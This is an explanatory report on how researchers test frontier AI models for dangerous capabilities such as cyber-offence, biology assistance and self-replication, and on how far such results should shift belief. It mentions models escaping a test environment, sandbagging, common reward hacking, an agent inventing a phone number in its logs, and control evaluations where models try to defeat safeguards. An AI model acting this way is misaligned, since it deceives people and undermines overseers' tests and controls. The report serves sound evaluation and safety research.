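# Evidence for dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models: what would justify concern

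## What a dangerous capability is, and what makes an observation evidence of one

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that removes or weakens an obstacle on a credible path to serious harm. Researchers at AI companies, government institutes and universities look for such abilities in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They test, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks, guide an untrained person through laboratory work, or pursue a goal for long periods without supervision. Their results influence which models companies release and what protections they add. The results are also used in public debate, where people who think AI could do enormous damage are repeatedly asked for a real example.

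People who ask for evidence that AI is dangerous ask for different things. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, asks for a mechanism. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines are superintelligent and want to take over the world, then asks how this would lead to human extinction. He writes that he has never seen anyone who fears this outcome answer with any sophistication. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, ask for facts. They complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence for its title but is not. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is stricter. It asks for the kind of evidence used in evidence-based policy-making and rejects narrative arguments and ad hoc forecasting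 models as substitutes.

People usually offer one of three kinds of example as evidence of a dangerous capability. Some point to a scientific discovery, and argue that an AI system that has found something new in biology or mathematics could perhaps find something harmful too. Others point to misuse, where a person got further towards a harmful goal with a model's help than they would have without it. Others point to autonomous action by an agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to reach a goal. The models that escaped an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 are an example. Well before these examples appeared, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, assistance with discoveries that unlock new weapons, and "self-proliferation", which covers breaking out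 of a local environment, earning money and buying computing power to run other AI systems.

Many discoveries made with AI come from specialised tools, which are systems trained for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. Their success shows what these tools can do in the hands of scientists who know how to use them, but much less about a general model that anyone can open in a browser. The line between specialised and general systems is blurry. Shevlane and colleagues defined the frontier only loosely, as models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the best existing ones and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities, and they conceded that working out this average would take many judgement calls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many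 classes of biological molecules, as a general-purpose system because scientists can adapt it to other tasks, such as designing peptides. But all of those tasks concern molecules. AlphaFold 3 cannot guide a beginner through a procedure or write an email, so it belongs with the specialised tools when the question is what AI enables a novice to do.

### Can, would, and what follows

Calling a model dangerous usually involves three claims: that the model can do something harmful, that someone (or the model itself) would do it, and that harm would follow. An example can establish one of these claims without establishing the others.

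Bengio and colleagues define a capability as what a person or system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model that fails a task when a tester simply asks may succeed when the tester words the request better, gives it software tools or trains it further. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Every test result therefore depends on both the model and the amount of elicitation.

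Propensity is a model's tendency to use an ability in a given way. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing it separately from capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's August 2026 guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives two examples of how capability and propensity can differ. A model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous even though it does exactly what it was told. Another model may break rules in a misguided attempt to be helpful but be too weak for that to matter much.

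With misuse, the intentions that matter are mostly human. Safeguards against it, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, limit what a released model will do but leave its underlying ability in place. A refusal during a test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers run such tests. The process includes checking whether a low score comes from refusals, or from a model deliberately underperforming, before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

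Harm also depends on where a model is deployed. Loss of control means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. For example, a model has a chance to copy itself onto new machines when it has access to a cloud-computing account, but not when it only answers questions for a shop's customers.

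Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intended). The assumption is practical because propensity is harder to test than ability. A model may state in a test that it does not object to being shut down, but this does not show what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. The rule is sensible for deciding how tightly to guard a model, but using it to argue that harm is coming would beg the question, because it assumes that the abilities will be used harmfully, which many sceptics reject. Shevlane and colleagues also note in passing that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

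In a December 2024 exchange on the forum LessWrong, *A shortcoming of concrete demonstrations as AGI risk*, one participant thought that unconvincing demonstrations were just weak ones, and that the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, could probably have persuaded some people who doubted nuclear weapons. The other imagined somebody who believes that nobody would be stupid enough to switch on an AI that would kill people, or that managers and governments would step in. Only a demonstration in which real people died could refute that belief. The first participant largely conceded. When someone asks for an example, it therefore helps to find out which claim they doubt. Marcus, for example, doubts that annihilation would follow even if an AI had the ability and the motive, so another impressive test score would not answer his objection.

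### Ladders and gates

The definition at the start refers to an obstacle on a path, and a metaphor from CSIS makes this easier to apply. The path is a threat pathway, the sequence of steps by which a named actor could reach a named harm. A gate at the end of the path marks the point beyond which the harm becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how difficult it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The actor climbs to it on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff, access, equipment and anything else the job requires. Every actor starts with part of the ladder already built, though a state has most of it and a hobbyist very little.

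A model can help someone complete steps towards causing harm by supplying information, writing code, translating, planning or finding out why something failed. What it cannot supply matters just as much, since a person who reads its explanation of uranium enrichment still has no centrifuges or uranium. On this account, an ability is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. It is *significantly* dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. The same model can therefore help a novice only slightly while seriously helping a trained expert who lacked one thing.

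OpenAI uses a similar test. Under its safety framework, the company tracks an ability as a source of severe harm only if someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to the harm, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same study scored OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because the company consults outsiders about them but approves them itself. Few people outside the company may therefore have checked the reasoning behind the pathway.

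Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what the actor could already do with other means, such as a search engine, a textbook or a hired expert. Uplift is the measured improvement in what people achieve with a model's help. Both depend on what the model is compared with. Bengio and colleagues count existing AI models among the other means, so if each new model is a little more helpful than the last, none need ever show a large marginal risk, even though the series as a whole has greatly increased what people can do. Anyone who reports a small marginal risk should say whether the comparison was with last year's model or with no model at all.

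The picture has its limits. Rungs have no unit, and one missing rung may block an actor completely or may be something they can buy in an afternoon. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can supply an ability the model lacks, or pass the work to hired people or to another AI system. The ladder is best taken as a checklist, and CSIS supplies one, which asks:

1. which harm is in question, and at what point it counts as done;
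2. who the actor is, and how much of the ladder they have to begin with;
3. which bottleneck the model eases or takes away;
4. how much faster, larger, more dependable or better hidden the harm becomes, and how much less skill it takes;
5. what people and physical obstacles still stand in the way;
6. whether defenders gain from the same ability.

Propaganda is a good example because describing it doesn't give anyone instructions for causing harm. Suppose five people want to swing a city referendum with invented stories. "Influencing the public" is too vague to test, so the threshold here is changing the result, which requires swaying 3,000 voters. The five know local politics, can write, and have a few social media accounts with hardly any followers. Their obvious bottleneck is labour, and a model removes it by letting them produce thousands of differently worded posts a day instead of twenty.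 This greatly increases the scale and speed of their campaign, and the varied wording may also help them avoid detection, since identical posts are easy to spot.

But their plan fails on the fifth question, because they have no audience and the platforms can delete their accounts. CSIS gives this as its reason for thinking that meaningful political influence remains difficult even though AI can generate propaganda at scale. The campaign's opponents can also use the same kind of model to find the false stories and answer them quickly. The model gives the five many more stories, but they already had enough. The verdict is different for an actor that already has an audience, such as a government-controlled national broadcaster or a company that runs a popular chatbot, whose users come to it with questions.

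The checklist also shows which observations would be relevant to the case. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, report that in experiments AI-written content can be as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs, and that real-world use for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. The experimental finding concerns the quality of the text. For the five people in the example, the useful observation would be a record of how many real voters saw the posts and how long the accounts lasted when someone without a following tried this.

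### How far an observation should move anyone

An observation is evidence of a danger only so far as it is likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. This is a consequence of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Let *p* be the probability someone gives a claim beforehand, *a* the chance of the observation if the claim is true, and *b* its chance if the claim is false. The probability afterwards is

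*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the result is just *p* again, however striking the observation was.

In an invented example with illustrative numbers, an observer starts out 5% confident that a model materially helps novices with some dangerous task. The model then takes a written quiz on the subject. It has a 90% chance of passing if it does help novices, and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because many models can recall textbook answers without being much use to a beginner in a lab. Later, experimenters run a trial in which some novices have the model and others do not. The trial has a 60% chance of detecting an effect if the model helps, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't.

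| Observation | Chance if the model helps | Chance if it does not | Belief afterwards, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the quiz | 90% | 60% | about 7% |
| Model fails the quiz | 10% | 40% | about 1% |
| Trial finds that it helps | 60% | 5% | about 39% |
| Trial finds no effect | 40% | 95% | about 2% |

Suppose that out of 2,000 models like this one, 100 help novices and 1,900 do not. If 90 of the models that help and 1,140 of the others pass the quiz, a model that passes has a 90 in 1,230 chance (about 7%) of being one that helps. If the trial gives a positive result for 60 of the models that help and 95 of the others, a model with a positive result has a 60 in 155 chance (about 39%). Even after a positive result in the trial, which is the better test, the claim that the model helps novices is more likely false than true, which is a reason to run the trial again.

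The quiz is still useful for clearing weak models. A model that helps novices would seldom fail it, so a failure lowers the observer's confidence that the model helps novices more than a null result in the trial does. A pass is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and once every new model passes, a pass carries almost no information. Developers' practice fits this fairly well. The Frontier Model Forum describes starting with inexpensive benchmark comparisons, which can clear a model weaker than one already judged safe, and then testing stronger models on particular bottlenecks and in simulations where novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without the model.

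Null results need more care than the table suggests. The trial's 60% chance of detecting a real effect assumes that participants got the best out of the model. If poor elicitation cut that chance to 20%, a null result would lower the observer's estimate only from 5% to about 4%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or under-elicit what models can do. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step significantly improved its performance. Testers can partly correct for under-elicitation by using versions of a model without safety training, or by training it for the task. A null result is then stronger evidence, provided nobody steals the model and elicits more from it.

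*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Bengio and colleagues describe an apparently opposite error, an "evaluation gap" in which test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Both can be right, because the typical user gets less out of a model than its scores suggest, while the most skilled and determined user may get more than any tester did. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that real tasks often have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, so a score may overstate or understate the harm a model could cause.

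Many observations can also add up to little evidence if they aren't independent. A model that passes one good biology quiz will probably pass nine others, whether or not it is any use to a novice, so the tenth pass should hardly change the observer's estimate. If the ten passes were independent, they would raise that estimate from 5% to about 75%. An anecdote is also weak evidence when a thousand people try something and only the one startling success circulates, because such a success would have turned up anyway.

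Readers may also start from a figure other than 5%. Someone who starts at 1% ends up at about 11% after the positive trial, and someone who starts at 30% ends up at about 84%. They can agree on every detail of the experiment and still disagree about the model, and it would be more accurate for the first to say "I thought this very unlikely to begin with" than "the evidence is poor". Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, objects to attaching numbers to human extinction because people have no framework for assigning them. He has a point about extinction, since nobody can run the trial and the chances *a* and *b* are as much guesswork as the starting figure. The objection is weaker against a narrow claim about novices and one model, where experimenters can estimate how often their trial gives false alarms. A reader who distrusts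 every starting figure can still ask how much likelier the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the example, the trial result would be twelve times likelier and the quiz result one and a half times.

Moving from 5% to 39% changes only the observer's belief about the model's ability. If the observer hasn't changed their views about who would misuse the model and what obstacles those people would still face, the expected added harm rises nearly eightfold, from a figure that may have been tiny or alarming. That result might well fall short of the usual standard for evidence-based policy. Whether it is enough to act on depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

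## Tests of what models can do on their own

The written quiz in the invented example has many real counterparts, from sets of exam questions to simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. Testers build nearly all of them in the same way. They begin with a threat pathway, ask which of its steps a model might take over, and choose tasks to represent those steps. The tasks are substitutes, such as a simulated network or questions about laboratory problems that also come up in ordinary research, because testers can't let a model attack a working hospital's computers. In the next step, called elicitation, the testers give the model software tools, time and a large allowance of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and they often switch off its safeguards. Finally, they set the same tasks to people, because a model's score of 45% is hard to interpret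 without knowing that specialists score 38%.

The choice of tasks limits what can be concluded from these tests. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it. A task may also represent a step that was never what limited attackers.

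Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0, then its leading model, are an early example of the procedure. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tested the model on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and reasoning about itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. To learn from failed attempts at long tasks, they recorded which milestones the agent reached and how much human help it needed.

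Models have improved a great deal since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 the best ones completed over 40%. On simplified tests of self-replication, which is similar to what DeepMind calls self-proliferation, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

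### Biology and the expert baseline

A widely cited biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name. It consists of 322 practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Virologists with internet access answered questions within their own specialties and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

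The virologists work with viruses for a living, yet they got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. People can evidently do this work without doing well on the test, and a high score may not show that a person or model can do the work.

AISI uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology experts. They overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% above them, which works out to a score of about 61%.

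Question-and-answer tests leave out much of what it takes to put knowledge into practice. The examiner has already worked out what to ask, which a beginner may be unable to do. The tests don't measure skill in handling equipment and materials. They also treat each question separately, whereas the steps of a laboratory procedure depend on one another. Suppose a beginner carries out a 20-step procedure and gets each step right 95% of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, the beginner succeeds about 36% of the time. Advice that helped the beginner correct half of the mistakes would raise that to about 60%, even if the beginner knew no more biology.

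Tests of planning and troubleshooting are therefore more relevant. AISI asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and two other models grade them from 1 to 10. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory checks of some of the protocols supported the grades. AISI also tested models' advice on experiments that had gone wrong, and the best models did up to 90% better than human experts.

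Agents did less well at the longer task of designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases from only a general instruction, but they struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. An agent can therefore succeed at parts of a task and still fail to complete it. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may no longer have this weakness.

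All of these results set a model working alone against an expert. Measuring uplift takes a trial with human participants.

### Breaking into simulated networks

Cybersecurity is easier to test realistically, because a simulated computer network is still a computer network. For years testers relied on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved beyond these challenges because they are too simple and unrealistic, and seldom include defenders who monitor the system. It began building cyber ranges, whole simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when something fails.

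One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy.

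| Results in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
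| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in the table mean little. If each version of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones on any run, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 completions would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The early failure on Cooling Tower is also hard to interpret. That range focuses on the systems that run industrial machinery, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so AISI learned almost nothing about its skill with the industrial ones.

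In its earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with stronger security and no planted route. It represents an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI wanted to find out whether a model could discover a way through such a network by itself, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

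Both Astra models solved the range on their own. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared this with the five months AISI spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it.

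Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model can reliably break into this network. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably higher than 78%. But all twelve runs had the same target, so they can't be used to estimate how many other networks the model could break into.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which makes the result better evidence of the models' ability but poor evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product. The result applies most to people who bypass the safeguards, people who steal the model, and the approved security professionals to whom OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals.

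The network had automated security controls, but nobody was defending it in real time. The test therefore doesn't show whether either model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage while people were trying to stop it. The median time was 15.4 hours, so an alert security team would have had most of a day to notice something. How much this weakens the case for concern depends on the target, since many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks at night.

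A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so one step on the CSIS ladder was already done for them. The runs are therefore good evidence about what these models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

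Other conditions had mixed effects. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also fewer obstacles. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up information that a real attacker could. This was a sensible precaution, since AISI has had an incident of its own with agents on its ranges. AISI describes the results as a floor on the models' abilities and says they support OpenAI's decision to give both models its top cyber risk rating, "Critical".

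*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports trials in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software products. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular labels Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, which may be chance, or may mean that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. In either case, solving a Hard challenge is weaker evidence of dangerous capability than the label suggests.

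### How fast the tasks are lengthening

A range test shows only whether a model succeeds or fails, so AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to measure the pace of change. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

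If the horizon starts at *h* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*h* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at 8 months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

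Those six tasks are the main weakness of the estimate. The longest takes 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell where the newest models would start to fail, and it has timed few people on the long tasks. Across the whole set, it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million. The published horizons therefore understate what a user who allowed more tokens could get. The trend is fairly robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out.

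Other groups get similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Results for general software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply 4.2 months. The agreement is more reassuring about the arithmetic than about the method, because all three estimates measure models by the time people would need, and any flaw in that measure would affect them all.

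### The argument from inability

For several years, people used tests like these mainly for reassurance. They reasoned that a model that cannot pass a biology quiz can hardly help someone make a biological weapon. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a Transformer article from around the start of 2025, METR's Lawrence Chan describes AI companies as implicitly relying on low scores in this way.

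The argument has two premises. Any model able to give serious help with the harm could pass the test, and this model, with proper elicitation, fails it. If both are true, the model cannot give serious help, and nobody needs to ask who would misuse it or whether its safeguards work. This made the argument convenient, but it no longer applies.

Tests can understate what a model can do if testers don't elicit its abilities properly. On one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded with 5% of the flaws of a certain type. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded with 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* uses this case to argue that testing can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but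 never an upper one. Ruling out misuse is somewhat easier, because testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers would. They can probably do this if the attacker is an amateur, but may not if it is a state.

Companies have also extended the argument to models that do not exist yet. They argue that a model will show milder "precursor" abilities before it shows dangerous ones, so a developer who finds no precursors can safely continue until the next test. This reasoning fails if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together, or if the time between them is shorter than the time between tests. Testers can also misjudge how soon models will gain an ability. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

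Once a model passes, the second premise is false and the argument no longer holds. A pass does not prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer now needs another reason to think that releasing it is safe. Chan describes the replacement argument as a claim that the model cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely. Testing that claim means testing the safeguards. Some tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. In others, called control evaluations, people assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards and devise strategies for it to use. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops control evaluations, compares this with the way banks guard against dishonest tellers without knowing which ones are dishonest. Shlegeris predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year.

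In cybersecurity, arguments that models are too weak to be dangerous have failed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI relies instead on tighter safeguards, monitoring, and vetting of people who want wider access. Evidence about such protections is mixed. In its work up to 2025, AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but for some kinds of harmful request its experts needed 40 times as much effort on one model as on another from six months earlier.

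Countermeasures offer far less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. Developers of open-weight models still have to rely on their models being unable to do serious harm. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from its 2025 estimate of 6 to 10 months, but cautioned that this does not predict whether they will match the frontier's more recent jumps. If they do, a given ability may be limited to companies with safeguards for less than a year.

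### Why a score can be too high or too low

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, can overstate or understate what models can do. They can overstate it because anyone who can specify a task precisely enough to score it can also train a model on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever worked. These training tasks may be nearly indistinguishable from test questions, and developers use some of the same software platforms for both. A model can become excellent at well-defined tasks with a clear end without improving as much at the messier work those tasks are meant to represent. Test questions also leak into training data, sometimes paraphrased.

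Low scores can also understate what a model can do. An agent may be able to do a job but fail because it cannot pass a website's check for human users or work an awkward menu. Testers who run hundreds of tasks also have to keep the budget for each one small, so they measure average performance, whereas an early warning depends on the best performance achievable with more money and time. AISI found that in late 2024 the best supporting software raised success rates on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40%, compared with the same generation of models in a basic setup.

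More troublingly, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but in its work up to 2025 it saw no evidence that they did it unprompted. Testers can try to prevent sandbagging by training a model on the task until it shows its full ability. This works only where people have good examples to train it on, so it would miss a skill that no human has.

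Sandbagging cannot produce a false pass, which is one reason to trust successes more than failures. But a success does not conclusively establish the ability, although *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* holds that it does. The model may have seen the answer in training, or it may have used reward hacking, getting a high score by a route the test's designers did not intend. Kapoor and colleagues report that reward hacking is common when agents work without supervision. Someone has to read the record of what the agent did before treating a pass as proof.

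### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks that people examine closely, which they call open-world evaluations. A typical one involves real users and services and would take a person days or weeks. Humans may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading its logs.

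For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant filling in forms, publishing a privacy policy and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. They told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, because the experiment suggested that agents might soon be able to submit spam apps in bulk.

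Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the method's drawbacks. With one or two runs, luck can affect the results more than the difference between two models does, so the method cannot rank them. A single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen. Every human intervention makes it harder to tell how much of the result to credit to the model. Other researchers can seldom repeat the experiment exactly, partly because an agent with internet access may find a solution that someone has posted since the first run. Reviewers need expertise and time, and may still miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. In many of the examples that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, the only account came from the people who ran the experiment.

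Dangerous capabilities are also hard to test because the most informative real-world test would often be a crime. Testers can let an agent publish a harmless app under Apple's oversight, but they cannot let one attack a company without its consent. Zero Energy is a compromise that gives models one long task in a sealed simulation, examines closely how they went about it, and uses enough runs to measure reliability. To learn whether a model could get past people trying to stop it, testers will have to put defenders inside the simulation. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

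## Experiments that measure how much a model helps people

In all of these tests, a model works alone. Most misuse would involve a person who does the work and consults a model along the way, so the outcome would also depend on what that person thinks to ask and whether they can use the answer. Researchers study how people perform with a model's help in uplift trials, where everyone attempts the same task but only some people have a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" also covers beneficial gains, and that whether an increase in ability is good or bad depends on who benefits and what they want to do.

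### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about, often students with a little scientific training, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the most motivated might all choose the model, and they might have done better even without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent, motivation and everything else that matters, so if the group with the model does much better, the model is the most likely explanation.

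The group without a model can normally use the internet, as a real attacker could, so the result is closer to marginal risk than that of any test of a model alone. In a 2023 classroom exercise, people without scientific training got chatbots to give them information that could be misused, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that the study did not compare this with what they could have found online. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so its baseline does not rise with each new model.

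Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they ask them either to write a plan or to do a harmless task that takes similar skills. Experts grade the results without knowing who had the model, since a grader who expects it to help might mark its users more generously. Careful researchers also register their main measure of success before they start. Otherwise, with several tasks and several ways to score each, they could pick whichever comparison happened to favour the model.

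RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI published two of the first trials whose control group had only the internet in early 2024. RAND had 45 people in 15 teams write plans for a biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models, which dated from summer 2023, made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were (P = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found small improvements that were not statistically significant.

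### Trials that stop at a written plan

AISI later found a much larger effect. It asked people without expertise to write a protocol for producing a virus in a laboratory. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and multiplying them by 4.7 does not make success 4.7 times as likely. If a share *p* of the internet group succeeds and the odds ratio is *r*, the share of the model group that succeeds is

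*rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

AISI reports its result as an odds ratio of 4.7, so its practical meaning depends on how often people succeed without a model. If 10% succeed without one, their odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 4.7 to 9, which is 4.7 successes in 13.7 attempts, or about 34%.

| Success rate with the internet only | Odds ratio 2.8 | Odds ratio 4.7 | Odds ratio 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
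| 1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 24% | 34% | 47% |
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 89% |

With a model whose odds ratio is 4.7, 1,000 people who try would produce about 35 more feasible protocols if 1% of them would have succeeded without it, and over 240 more if 10% would have.

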